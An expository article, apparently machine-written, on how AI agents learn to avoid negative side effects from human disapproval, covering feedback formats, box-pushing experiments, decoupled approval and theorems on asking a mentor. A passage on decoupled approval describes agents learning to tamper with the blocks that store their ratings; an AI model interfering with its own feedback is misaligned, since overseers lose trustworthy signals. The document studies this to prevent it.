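# Side effects that must happen before an agent can learn that people disapprove of them

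## How an agent learns from disapproval, and what the first side effect costs

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that chooses actions to carry out a task, such as steering a robot, sending emails or editing files. Its actions change more than the task requires, and people dislike some of the extra changes. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) calls these negative side effects, which it defines as undesired effects that the agent's model of its surroundings leaves out. Designers cannot foresee them all. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida whose specification didn't mention faeces. It ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle as specified, smearing the mess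 around the house.

One response is to let people teach the agent once it is at work. A person watches and objects to what the agent has just done, and the agent avoids such actions from then on. But the agent has to do something at least once before anyone can object to it. That is acceptable when the side effect is a dirty floor, but the method doesn't help the owner of a single valuable vase if the agent has to break the vase to learn to keep away from it.

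### A robot, a rug and a vase

Suppose a household robot pushes a laundry basket from the bedroom to the washing machine. The shortest way crosses a rug and passes close to a vase on a low stand. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, here the robot, improves its behaviour by trial and reward. A state describes the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, whether it is pushing the basket and what kind of floor is under it. An action is something the robot can do next, such as move one step to the left. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The reward is a number that the designers assign to each action in each state. If the robot loses one point every second, the fastest route earns the highest total reward.

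Together these make up a Markov decision process, ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S and A are the sets of states and actions, and R is the reward function. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. An optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

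R contains nothing about the rug. If the basket's wheels stain it, the robot's total reward stays the same, so a policy that is optimal under R can stain the rug on every trip.

Disapproval can fill the gap. Here it means a person's signal that an action was or would be unacceptable, which doesn't include what to do instead. Disapproval given after the agent has acted in the real environment is executed-action feedback. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built an early and influential version called TAMER. A trainer watches the agent and sends positive or negative signals, and the program learns to predict them and takes the action with the best prediction. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, replied with COACH, a method that treats the signal as a comment on how an action compares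 with the agent's current behaviour.

Whether people disapprove of an action can depend on how the agent behaved before it. In one experiment, participants trained a virtual dog whose third walk was always the same mediocre one, and rated the first step of that walk on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 after two bad walks, −18.3 after two equally mediocre walks, and −10.8 after two good ones. So a robot that has just stopped ramming the door frame may well earn praise for crossing the rug. In both TAMER and COACH, though, the trainer comments only after seeing the action.

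For side effects in particular, Saisubramanian and colleagues leave the task reward alone and add a second function to it, a learned penalty, which predicts how bad the side effects of an action in a given state are. The agent first collects judgements. It then fits the penalty to them, counting an approved action as zero and a disapproved one as a fixed positive amount. A regression model extends the result to states and actions that nobody has judged. Finally the agent computes a new policy that takes both functions into account. (The judgements need not concern executed actions, as the authors' own box-pushing experiments show, but executed actions are the natural source once a robot is at work in someone's house.)

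There is more than one way to weigh the penalty against the task. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, simply add the two functions with fixed weights:

R(s, a) = θ₁ R_T(s, a) + θ₂ R̂_N(s, a)

Here R_T stands for the task and R̂_N for the learned penalty, which enters as a loss. In the 2022 paper, the agent puts the task first but has a slack, the amount of task reward it may give up to avoid side effects. With a slack of four seconds, the robot goes around the rug if the detour takes three seconds but drives over it if the detour takes ten.

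### Why the first harm goes unpenalised

The difficulty comes from the order in which things happen.

1. The learned penalty rests on judged actions. For an action unlike any that a person has judged, it keeps whatever value the designers gave it at the start.
2. Under executed-action feedback, people judge only what the agent has already done.
3. The agent chooses by task reward and learned penalty together.
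4. If the starting value is zero, a harmful action of a new kind therefore carries no penalty the first time. Where it lies on the fastest route, the agent takes it.

An agent's estimate of disapproval commonly starts at zero. Anand and Saisubramanian's algorithm, for example, begins by marking every action in every state as safe, because the agent has no prior knowledge of side effects. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* that in standard reinforcement learning, an agent gets feedback on an action in a state only when it takes that action there. They were concerned with agents that interfere with their own feedback, but the point also applies to side effects.

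Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that feedback on an agent's behaviour is "only reactive", and that to prevent unacceptable outcomes, people must be able to convey that something is undesirable before it occurs. Most research at the time ran in simulators, where the worst that could happen was a restart. Outside simulators, an assistant could write an email it should never write, or a robot could injure a bystander, and the agent has to learn about such states without visiting them. Knox and Stone had opened their TAMER paper by saying that a car should not learn to drive by crashing into road barriers. They proposed reducing the number of trials an agent needs, which leads to fewer crashes but cannot eliminate them as long as the trainer comments after the crash.

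At best, an agent causes one harm of each kind before it learns to avoid it. People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, according to MacGlashan and colleagues, whose own robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds. Such a robot makes between 6 and 24 more decisions before a "no" arrives. A single "no" may also be too weak to change which action the agent chooses. Knox and Stone found that their agents needed no special mechanism for trying new things, because repeated disapproval eventually pushes an action's predicted value below that of some alternative. The agent then tries the alternative, and if that causes a different kind of harm, people have to disapprove of it in turn before the agent learns to avoid it.

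A watchful person can prevent the damage by objecting to a near miss. When the basket passes a hand's breadth from the vase, the agent has acted but broken nothing, and she can object then. If the agent learns a penalty for passing that close, the vase survives. Many household lessons probably work this way. But someone in the room has to foresee the harm, and there has to be some visible warning, which there isn't when an email goes to the wrong person.

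Saisubramanian and colleagues explicitly restrict their method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, and that do not stop the agent from finishing its task.

### Costly, irreversible, one-off

Discussions of side effects tend to run three properties together. An effect can be costly. It can be irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo it, or only that the agent cannot. And it can be one-off, meaning that it can happen only once to a given object. These come apart in ordinary household cases:

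| Effect | Cost | Can the robot undo it? | Can anyone? | Can it happen again to the same thing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stain on the rug | small | no | yes, a cleaner | yes |
| Flooded kitchen | large | no | yes, at a price | yes |
| Noise that wakes the household at night | moderate | no | no | yes |
| Broken jam jar | small | no | no | no |
| The only vase, broken | large | no | no | no |

Authors differ on who must be able to undo a side effect for it to count as reversible, and this causes the most confusion. In their 2020 taxonomy, Saisubramanian and colleagues count an effect as reversible if either the agent or outside help can undo it. Marks on a wall are reversible because someone can repaint it, while a broken vase is irreversible whatever the agent's skills. The 2022 paper describes the side effects in its experiments, such as a dirtied rug, as irreversible by the agent. A dry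 cleaner might still be able to clean the rug, which would make that effect reversible under the 2020 definition.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) shows that whether a fall is irreversible can depend on the surroundings and on whether someone puts the object back. In the experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to move an object around a table, and nobody put the object back if it fell off. As the target moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 0.10 to 0.95. With a shelf added just below the edge, within the arm's reach, the object left the table as often as before, but no run ended in a state from which the arm could not recover. No run ended in such a state either when the simulator reset the scene after each attempt, roughly as a person would by picking the object up off the floor.

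Learning from disapproval is useless, however, when the side effect is one-off, because the agent has no later occasion to use what it learned. The lesson can still be useful when the effect is irreversible. Nobody can give the household back an hour of lost sleep, but the robot can learn from the complaint at breakfast and apply the lesson every night afterwards. Irreversibility matters because it makes the harm from the first occurrence permanent, whereas a removable stain only needs cleaning. Whether anyone should mind depends on how serious that harm is. The jam jar and the vase have the same answers in every column except that one, and few people would redesign a robot to save a jam jar.

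### What a lesson saves

Some invented figures, in arbitrary units, make the difference plain. Let h be the harm each time the effect occurs, and n the number of times it would occur if the robot never learned. Let g be the share of the later occurrences that the lesson prevents. If the robot learns from the first occurrence, it saves

g × h × (n − 1)

Suppose a robot does 5 units of damage each time it stains the rug, and it has 200 passes ahead of it. Without learning, the damage comes to 1,000. If the robot learns perfectly after the first pass (g = 1), the damage is only 5, a saving of 995. Breaking the only vase does 100 units of damage. This can happen only once (n = 1), so the saving is zero, however quickly and well the robot learns. Without learning, the rug damage would be ten times the vase damage, but disapproval after the fact prevents 99.5% of it.

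With ten similar vases in the house, the saving depends on g. A robot that applies the lesson of the broken vase to the other nine saves 900, while one that learns only to avoid that spot in the hall saves nothing and may go on to break all ten. Applying a judgement to similar cases that nobody has judged is called generalisation, and how well it works depends largely on how the designers let the agent describe its world. In a simulated vase task, Anand and Saisubramanian trained the penalty on only two features, whether a vase is present and whether the floor has a carpet. The robot's position was not a feature, so a judgement about one vase applied to every other vase on the same kind of floor. But somebody had to know in advance that vases matter. A robot with no feature for "vase" would have to find another pattern in its data, and might learn to avoid low stands instead.

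The vase may survive the robot's first trip. But if the robot has a 1% chance of breaking it on each trip, the chance that it survives 200 trips is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Shaik and Venkataraman give the general result that if the risk per step never falls below some fixed level above zero, the chance of having avoided the side effect shrinks towards zero as the steps add up. Unless somebody objects to the near misses, executed-action feedback can't lower this risk beforehand, because the disapproval comes only when the vase breaks.

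Results that count mistakes can hide the harm done by the first one. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, prove that an agent which corrects itself after the first error following each change in a user's preferences makes at most about one mistake per change. Their proof counts all mistakes equally. This is a good result for the tasks they had in mind, such as fetching someone's favourite drink, where a mistake means a second trip to the fridge. But the same bound would allow an agent to break the vase, since that takes only one mistake.

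The sums above exclude the time the robot spends on detours, and they apply only if someone is watching and objects immediately. Accounting for detour time and for missed or late objections would change the other amounts, but the zero would still be zero.

### When to ask first

An obvious alternative is for the robot to ask before it acts. Asking has a price too, since it interrupts someone, so a sensible robot would not ask about everything. A simple rule is to ask when

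p × h > c

where p is the robot's estimate of the probability that the person would disapprove, h is the harm if so, and c is the cost of the question. Again with invented figures: if a question costs 1 and the vase 100, the robot should ask as soon as it puts the probability of disapproval above 1%.

For the rug, the threshold depends on whether the robot will learn from the first stain. If someone will object to that stain and the robot will learn from it, asking prevents only one stain, and the threshold is 1 in 5. If nobody will be around to object, asking could prevent all 200 stains, and the threshold drops to 1 in 1,000. So h should be the harm that only a question would prevent. For one-off effects that is the whole harm, which is why asking matters most where learning afterwards is useless. People also don't always answer. Anand and Saisubramanian give each form of feedback both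 a cost and a probability that the person responds. If the owner replies only half the time, a question about the vase is worth half as much and the threshold doubles to 2%. The robot also needs a policy for what to do when the owner doesn't reply.

A serious weakness of the rule is that it fails when p is zero. A robot that has never considered that its basket might knock something over assigns zero probability to the owner's disapproval. Zero times any value is zero, so the robot does not ask, however valuable the vase. An agent that starts by assuming all its actions are safe has this problem with every side effect it has not yet caused. The rule therefore works when the agent already has doubts, but the agent often has none about the first side effect of a new kind.

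Liang and colleagues found a related failure in agents serving simulated users. They compared agents that only ask beforehand, agents that only take corrections afterwards, and agents that do both. On the first tasks, the agents that could ask did much better, while those that relied on corrections alone made large errors. After the users' preferences changed, the ask-only agent chose correctly in 35.7% of the household tasks, compared with 68.3% for the corrections-only agent and 44.8% for an agent with no memory. The ask-only agent had stored confident notes about each user, so it no longer detected any ambiguity and stopped asking. Unlike the robot in the hall, it had been uncertain at first, but the effect on p is the same.

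Training on forbidden actions also doesn't seem to teach agents to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes language-model agents that learned from examples of actions they must not take. No trained variant learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant. The paper concludes that agents have to learn this from positive examples of asking.

Designers could forbid p from ever reaching zero. Suppose they set a floor of 2% and enter 100 for every h, since an agent has no estimate of h for an effect it has never thought of. The robot then asks about every action it has no answer for yet. If it distinguishes 500 combinations of situation and action, it spends 500 on questions to protect a vase worth 100. With a lower floor, the robot goes back to not asking. Whatever the floor, the robot still lacks the knowledge that vases break and that people mind.

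That knowledge has to come from a source other than the breakage, since an untried action could have any result. Researchers have explored three sources. People can judge simulated or recorded behaviour, so that the robot learns from an imagined or past breakage without breaking the vase in the hall. They can also approve or reject each proposed action before it takes effect. Or designers can make the robot cautious by default, so that it leaves the vase and everything else it is unsure about untouched until someone permits a change.

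## Judging actions that need not have been carried out: the box-pushing experiments

An agent can ask about an action without carrying it out. It names a situation and a possible next step, such as pushing the basket to the left while standing on the rug, and a person answers yes or no. If the agent draws its questions at random, it needn't suspect harm to ask, so even an agent that assigns zero probability to disapproval can learn that people disapprove of pushing the basket on the rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested such questions in their 2022 paper, alongside other ways of learning the same penalty, some of which require the agent to act first. The approach first appeared in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020).

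The experiments used two simulated tasks on 15-by-15 grids. In box-pushing, a robot has to bring a box to a goal as fast as possible, and every action takes one unit of time. Pushing the box over one surface incurs a side-effect penalty of 10, which the authors call severe. Another surface carries a mild penalty of 5, and the rest of the floor is harmless. In the driving task, each move has a cost of 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle splashes water, for a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. The authors made five versions of each task, with the hazards in different places, and averaged their results over 100 trials of planning and execution. The human answers were simulated.

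### How much of the task the agent may give up

The robot's task reward is measured in time, while the penalty might represent the cost of cleaning a rug. Adding the two requires an exchange rate that somebody has to tune. The authors instead prioritize the task over avoiding side effects, and the slack (δ) limits how much task reward the robot may give up to avoid them.

Formally, let Q₁(s, a) be the task reward the agent can still expect if it takes action a in state s and then pursues the task as well as possible. When the agent turns to side effects, it may choose only among actions that satisfy

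max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s. The left side is what the action costs the task. If the agent loses at most (1 − γ)δ at every step, its losses, discounted and added up, come to at most δ. (The rule is cautious on the task's behalf. It also excludes a detour whose whole cost falls on a single step, even if the total would stay within δ.)

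A user can set the slack, or the agent can compute the smallest one that avoids all side effects. It plans the task, plans again without any harmful actions, and takes the difference between the two plans' expected costs. If the best route takes 20 units of time and the best harmless route takes 24, the slack is 4. If no harmless route exists, side effects are unavoidable and the user has to choose the slack. The experiments used 15% of the expected task cost in such cases, because problems with avoidable side effects had typically needed no more than that. The agent must know which actions are harmful to compute the slack, so it has to learn this first.

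An agent will use all the slack it is given, even if doing so reduces the side-effect penalty only slightly. In the authors' example, raising the slack from a quarter to half of the optimal task value removes a penalty of only three units, and many users would refuse that trade. In the two test tasks, however, the task cost barely changed as the authors raised the slack from 40% to 100% of the computed value, and the side-effect penalty tended to fall.

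### What has to happen before the person speaks

The formats differ in what must take place in the world before the agent has anything to learn from:

| Format | What happens first | What the agent records |
|---|---|---|
| Random query | The agent names a random state and action | The exact penalty |
| Approval | The agent names a random state and action | Zero if the person approves, a fixed penalty otherwise |
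| Corrections | The agent carries out its plan while a person watches | The person's replacement as acceptable, all other actions in that state as unacceptable |
| Demonstration | The person performs the task | Its own planned action as unacceptable wherever it differs from the person's |
| Exploration | The agent acts, partly at random | The penalty it has just incurred |

Nothing has to happen to the rug for random queries and approval. The random query is an ideal case, since few people could give an exact number for how bad a stain is. Approval requires only a yes or no. The authors simulated a strict person, who disapproves of every side effect, and a lenient one, who disapproves only of severe ones.

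With corrections, the agent acts for real, and a person stops it when they see something unacceptable and names a better move. Actions in these experiments cause harm immediately, so a person who waits until the box is on the rug can protect only the rest of the rug. To protect the whole rug, they have to anticipate the move, which requires watching the agent constantly.

In a demonstration, the person acts instead of the agent and presumably knows to walk around the rug. The agent treats the places where the person departed from the agent's own plan as evidence of harm there, but it doesn't imitate the route.

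Exploration is the format in which the agent has to do the damage. The agent took a random action with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and otherwise followed its usual plan. The experiments ran in a simulator that assigned the penalties, so no real rug was damaged. But a designer had to write those penalties into the simulator, so someone already knew that people would object to damaging the rug.

### Which formats worked

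Corrections needed the fewest samples, because each one specifies what the agent should do in that state. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced side effects with about 500 samples. Lenient approval did worse because it gave the agent no feedback about mild effects.

Five hundred questions is a lot for what the agent had to learn. In box-pushing, the model that predicted the penalty used two state features, whether the robot is pushing the box and which of three kinds of surface it is on, so there are only six combinations. Random questions often concern a robot without a box, or plain floor, where there is nothing to disapprove of. But a household could answer all 500 without the rug getting dirty. The paper's comparison doesn't give approval credit for this, because it measures the penalty the agent incurs using what it has learned and leaves out any dirtying of the rug while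 someone is giving corrections. For a harm that can happen only once, counting that damage could reverse the ranking of corrections and approval.

Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but they did not always minimise side effects, even with a larger budget. They give the agent few examples of unacceptable actions, and none from places the person never visited. The agent also can't tell mild harm from severe harm. It treats every difference from its own plan as evidence of harm, although the person may have preferred another harmless route. A demonstrated route can also be so slow that taking it would exceed the agent's slack.

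The order of the feedback formats changed when side effects were unavoidable in the box-pushing task. Strict approval did comparatively worse because it assigns the same fixed penalty to mild and severe harm, and an agent that must cross one of two rugs needs information about which one matters less. Demonstrations, which had done worse than the other formats, now matched them.

Exploration also worked after a reasonable number of episodes, although it covered only situations close to the agent's usual route. The authors suggest that this is often enough, since those are the situations the agent will meet, but it may not be enough if the environment's layout changes.

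### What the study assumes away

The authors leave out safety-critical effects. They also assume that each side effect appears immediately and is deterministic, meaning that a given action in a given state always causes it. The agent can't undo the effect, so it can lower the penalty only by avoiding the action.

These assumptions make questions about single actions much easier to answer. Pushing the box over the rug always dirties it, so one "no" is enough to rule it out. If a robot passing close to a vase might break it on one trip in a hundred, the person has to judge a risk. If the robot leaves a door open and the cat escapes an hour later, no single step looks objectionable when it happens. The method also requires a penalty that splits into separate amounts for separate actions, so it can't represent damage to a carpet that survives one crossing unharmed but wears through after fifty.

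The ranking of goals also matters, because an agent that has learned the correct penalty will still break the vase if the slack is too small for the detour. The authors acknowledge that the ranking may have to change for safety-critical effects.

They also tested what happens when the agent's description of the world leaves out the surface. Pushing the box then draws disapproval on the rug and approval elsewhere, but the agent can't tell the two situations apart, so it learns less well in every format. For such cases they propose that the agent share sample routes from its plan and the person change the surroundings, by covering the rug or moving the vase. In a second box-pushing experiment with 24 possible changes, at most five sample routes were enough to find a change that prevented the side effects. An agent that learned from 500 judgements, without a surface feature and with no slack,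 did not avoid the side effects.

### Judging one action while performing another

Random questions work well before the agent starts, but an agent already at work has to act while it asks. Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, lets it do both. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, executes one, and asks for a rating of the other. It learns only from the rating.

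Decoupling is meant to stop agents from learning to interfere with their own ratings. Suppose a robot can sweep the floor, which its owner rates at 1, or press a button that adds 10 to the next rating, which its owner rates at 0. If the robot gets ratings only for what it does, it receives 10 for pressing and 1 for sweeping, so it learns to press. With decoupling, pressing the button raises the rating of whichever action the robot asked about. Since that action is drawn independently of the one the robot takes, both actions benefit equally often, and sweeping stays ahead by 1 on average. The proof depends on this equality, and it fails if taking an action can raise the rating of that action in particular.

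The experiments tested decoupled approval in a simulated room where agents collected apples and could push the blocks that stored their ratings. Agents that received approval for the actions they executed tampered with the blocks in 18% of episodes. Agents with decoupled approval did so in 6%, the same rate as an agent whose feedback was out of reach. A trained network supplied the approval, so the experiments don't show how well people would do.

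Decoupling alone doesn't keep the robot off the rug, because the executed action comes from the same policy as the judged one and nobody checks it. Say the policy crosses the rug with probability p on each visit, and a single disapproval would end the habit. On every visit the robot asks about crossing with probability p and, independently, crosses with probability p. Over enough visits, the chance that it asks before the visit on which it first crosses is

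(1 − p) / (2 − p)

For p = 0.1, the robot has about a 47% chance of asking about crossing before it first crosses. In the other 53% of cases, it has already crossed or crosses in the same step as it asks. A smaller p brings the chance closer to one half but never above it, and if the robot always crosses, the chance is zero. Decoupling is an improvement over executed-action feedback, which gives a chance of zero for every p, but it still gives at most an even chance of getting feedback in time to save the only vase in the house.

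Uesato and colleagues contrast their method with one in which the agent describes each action to a supervisor, who scores it before the agent carries it out. They consider this impractical because the supervisor has to keep pace with the agent. Even if the supervisor can do so, a low score affects only what the agent learns and doesn't prevent the action, unless the designers also let the agent refrain from acting, an option the paper mentions.

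### Can people judge an action they haven't seen?

Saisubramanian and colleagues raise an objection to their own approval format. People may find it hard to approve or disapprove of a single action in isolation, because it conveys little about what the agent is trying to do. They think people often cannot feasibly answer questions about randomly chosen states and actions. "One cell to the left, with the box" could be the start of a safe detour or the last step before the rug. Uesato and colleagues add that a supervisor who judges an action that nobody took has to imagine its consequences. Both difficulties are smaller when the harm is immediate and the question specifies the surface, and they grow with the distance between the action and the harm.

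One response is to ask explicitly for a forecast. In the training method of *MONA* (2025), an overseer estimates how much an action improves future prospects. The agent optimises the immediate reward plus this estimate, and ignores rewards that come later. It therefore gains nothing from a long-term strategy whose steps make no sense to the overseer. This limits what the agent learns to pursue but doesn't improve the overseer's foresight. For example, an owner will approve of the agent's first step if they don't see that three more steps will take it into the vase.

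Uesato and colleagues point out that people find it more natural to judge where a robot proposes to go than to judge commands to its motors. An owner asked about "carrying the basket through the hall" may think of the vase. Describing actions at this level also gives the robot more discretion, because one approval covers many movements.

### Choosing where to ask, and how

Random questions waste people's time, and every format misses some information. In the January 2026 version of their work on adaptive querying, Anand and Saisubramanian let the agent choose both the situations it asks about and the format. The agent groups states by their features and samples at least one state from every group in each round, taking more from groups where its predictions have proved wrong. It therefore samples states with vases even while it predicts no harm there, if the features distinguish vases from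 empty floor.

To choose a format f, the agent picks the highest value of

ψ(f) / (V_f × C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε))

Here ψ(f) is the format's response probability and C(f) is its cost. V_f measures how far the agent's predictions diverge from the person's labels after using the format, so a low value means that the agent learned well from it. The second term favours formats the agent has seldom received. In that term, t is the round number, n_f is the number of responses so far in that format, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An earlier version, *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), includes ψ because people may be busy or away.

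The authors ran 100 trials in each of four simulated tasks: crossing a city with grass and puddles, walking past vases, pushing a box that the robot could wrap first, and the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road. Feedback was again simulated, apart from recorded human play and eye movements for Freeway. With penalties of 5 and 10, as before, adaptive querying incurred side-effect penalties similar to or lower than those of the competing methods. What it cost the task varied a good deal (lower is better):

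| Task | No learning | Adaptive querying | Full knowledge of the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 36.1 | 49.2 | 51.4 |
| Vases | 36.0 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| Box | 39.8 | 46.2 | 44.6 |
| Freeway | 61,661 | 1,726.5 | 3,759.8 |

In Freeway, avoiding cars also makes the chicken faster, because a car that hits it knocks it back. In the vase task, the robot's task cost was 75% higher than that of a robot that ignored vases. The authors describe the effect on task performance as not substantial, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. The agent here adds task reward and penalty with equal weights, so no slack limits the loss in task performance. The numbers also differ in the journal version of February 2026, where Anand and Saisubramanian report 64.8 for the city and 52.7 for the vases, which reverses the order of the two tasks.

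Tests of single feedback formats agreed with the 2022 results. Corrections needed the least feedback. Approval needed more samples but improved considerably when combined with corrections. The best order depended on the task, since demonstrations helped more before corrections in the box task and after them in the vase task. The paper uses this difference to argue for letting the agent choose the format as it goes.

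The journal version adds an experiment with 30 people and a real robot arm, which had to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box past obstacles that included a glass vase. Both kinds of feedback, approval and corrections, began with a simulated clip of a single action, so participants could object to a collision without waiting for one to happen. For approval, they clicked yes or no. For corrections, the real arm moved to the place in question only if the participant judged the action unsafe, and the participant then guided it by hand.

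Participants rated approval the least demanding format, with a workload of 2.11 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.62 for demonstrations. This weakens the objection about isolated actions, at least where a clip shows what the action does. But the ratings measure effort, not accuracy. The clips also came from a simulator whose builders knew where the obstacles were and which were fragile.

After the questions, the arm carried out its learned policy on the real table. Adaptive querying led to an average penalty of 3.83, compared with 10.50 when the agent relied on demonstrations alone and 11.55 when it chose its states at random. An older method that adapts to how reliably a person gives each kind of feedback scored 5.00. The advantage over that method is uncertain because the gap is about the size of the standard error on the 3.83 figure (1.21). Some side effects also still occurred with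 adaptive querying. If the learned penalty is wrong about the glass vase, the arm can break it on its first real run, and none of these methods guarantees a limit on the probability of that.

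## What can be guaranteed before an action has been tried: theorems on asking a mentor

The owner of an irreplaceable vase would like an upper limit on the probability that the robot breaks it, but no learning method can provide one without further assumptions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

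### Why an agent on its own can only guess

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The agent has to take one of the two actions.
2. The result is permanent, so later good behaviour can't make up for a wrong choice.
3. The agent has no prior knowledge that favours either action.
4. It can find out what an action does only by taking it.

Suppose two worlds differ only in which of two actions leads to Heaven and which leads to Hell. Before it chooses, the agent has seen the same things in both worlds, so whatever its algorithm, it takes the first action with the same probability q in both. It therefore ends up in Hell with probability q in one world and 1 − q in the other, and one of these is at least a half.

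Theorists express the loss as regret, the gap between how well the agent did and how well a reference policy would have done. If Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, the agent's expected regret in the worse world is at least half the reward it could have received there, however long it runs. Kosoy (2019) had made the same argument in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* about "traps", states that permanently lower the reward an agent can get.

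Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that errors are recoverable, which drops the premise that some side effects are permanent. Designers may reset the agent at intervals, or assume that it can get from any state to any other. Less obviously, they may compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell has no further regret, since all its actions there are equally bad, and a robot that has broken the vase can still get a perfect score by avoiding the pieces. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, examines agents that are certain to become optimal in this sense in any environment. Such agents must try everything infinitely often. The paper proves that, unless rewards close to the maximum are attainable, the strongest version of such an agent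 is eventually either destroyed or left unable to reach the states in which it would be destroyed.

Designers can also use prior knowledge, by telling the agent which actions are forbidden or giving it a policy that they know to be safe. But this works only for the harms that somebody has foreseen.

The remaining option is for the agent to ask a mentor, a person or policy that shows it what to do in the present situation. This drops the assumption that an agent learns about an action only by taking it. Kosoy points out that asking a mentor also draws on prior knowledge. People know a lot about vases that they would struggle to write down as a specification, and a mentor passes that knowledge on case by case.

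### Counting survival instead of average error

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives a mathematical model of an agent that can ask a mentor for help. It uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including small incidents that are still unacceptable, so breaking the vase counts. The agent meets T situations in sequence, and in each it either acts on its own or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows the action their own policy would take, and that action takes effect.

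Every action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it avoids catastrophe on that step if none has happened before. Writing μ_t for the payoff at step t, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The regret is the product of the mentor's payoffs minus the product of the agent's. The agent never observes payoffs, because one can see whether a vase broke but not how likely it was to break. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it can learn without anything breaking.

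The product is a much stricter measure than the average error. An agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 on each step has an average error of only 0.1%, but its chance of getting through 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The risk per step can even shrink towards zero as runs get longer without making the agent safe:

| Steps (T) | Survival if the risk per step is 1/√T | If it is 1/T | If it is 1/T^1.5 |
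|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 37% | 99.9% |

The average error goes to zero in every column, which is all that most theorems about learning guarantee. Plaut, Zhu and Russell also require the total risk to go to zero, which happens only in the last column. Each step of a run can only add to that total, but the total is lower for a longer planned run. The designers fix the run's length, T, in advance, and an agent built for a longer run is more careful from its first step.

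A product suits a harm that can happen only once. For ten similar vases, adding up the losses makes more sense, and the 2025 paper describes this sum as the total amount of irreversible damage. If the agent does no better than the mentor on any step, their products differ by no more than their sums do, so a limit on the summed losses also limits the probability of losing the only vase.

### What one answer reveals about the next situation

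A mentor's answer would be of little use if it applied only to the exact situation in which the agent asked, since a robot hardly ever meets the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore assume what they call local generalisation. They describe each situation x by n numbers, such as the basket's distance from the vase and its speed. If π(x) is the mentor's action in x, then for any two situations x and x′

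|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

When the agent is in situation x but uses the mentor's answer from x′, its safety changes by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. If L is 1 and the situations are 0.01 apart, reusing the answer adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

Without this assumption, a single error could be fatal no matter how familiar the situation looked. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that an agent then cannot avoid catastrophe if it asks the mentor on only a vanishing share of steps, even if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn by ordinary standards.

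### Asking is not enough in general

Local generalisation doesn't suffice either. Suppose the agent becomes self-sufficient, meaning that the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero as runs get longer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that its worst-case expected regret then approaches 1, the highest possible value. In that case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor is certain to avoid. This holds even if each situation is a single number drawn at random and the agent knows L and all the situations in advance.

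In the proof, each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. The interval is divided into f equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which action is right there. The right action is always safe. The wrong one is safe at the edges of the section, but its risk rises steadily, as steeply as local generalisation allows, to L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are safe at every edge, learning the right action in one section doesn't help the agent identify the right action in neighbouring sections, so it can only guess in a section where it has never asked the mentor.

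The number of sections, f, has to be well above the number of questions and well below the number of steps. If f is no larger than the number of questions, the agent can ask once in each section. If f equals the number of steps, a wrong guess carries so little risk that the agent's chance of survival stays above e^(−L/2), or about 61% for L = 1.

With a million steps, 10,000 questions, 20,000 sections and L = 1, at least half of the sections never get a question. Roughly 500,000 steps fall in those sections, and the agent guesses wrong on about half of them. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 80,000, so the agent's chance of getting through all those steps is below 5%. If it asks on one step in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, and there are again twice as many sections as questions, it has practically no chance.

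In this construction, though, the mentor's right answer switches arbitrarily from one small part of the interval to the next, so the agent can't infer a rule from any number of answers. A person who steers baskets around vases presumably follows some pattern.

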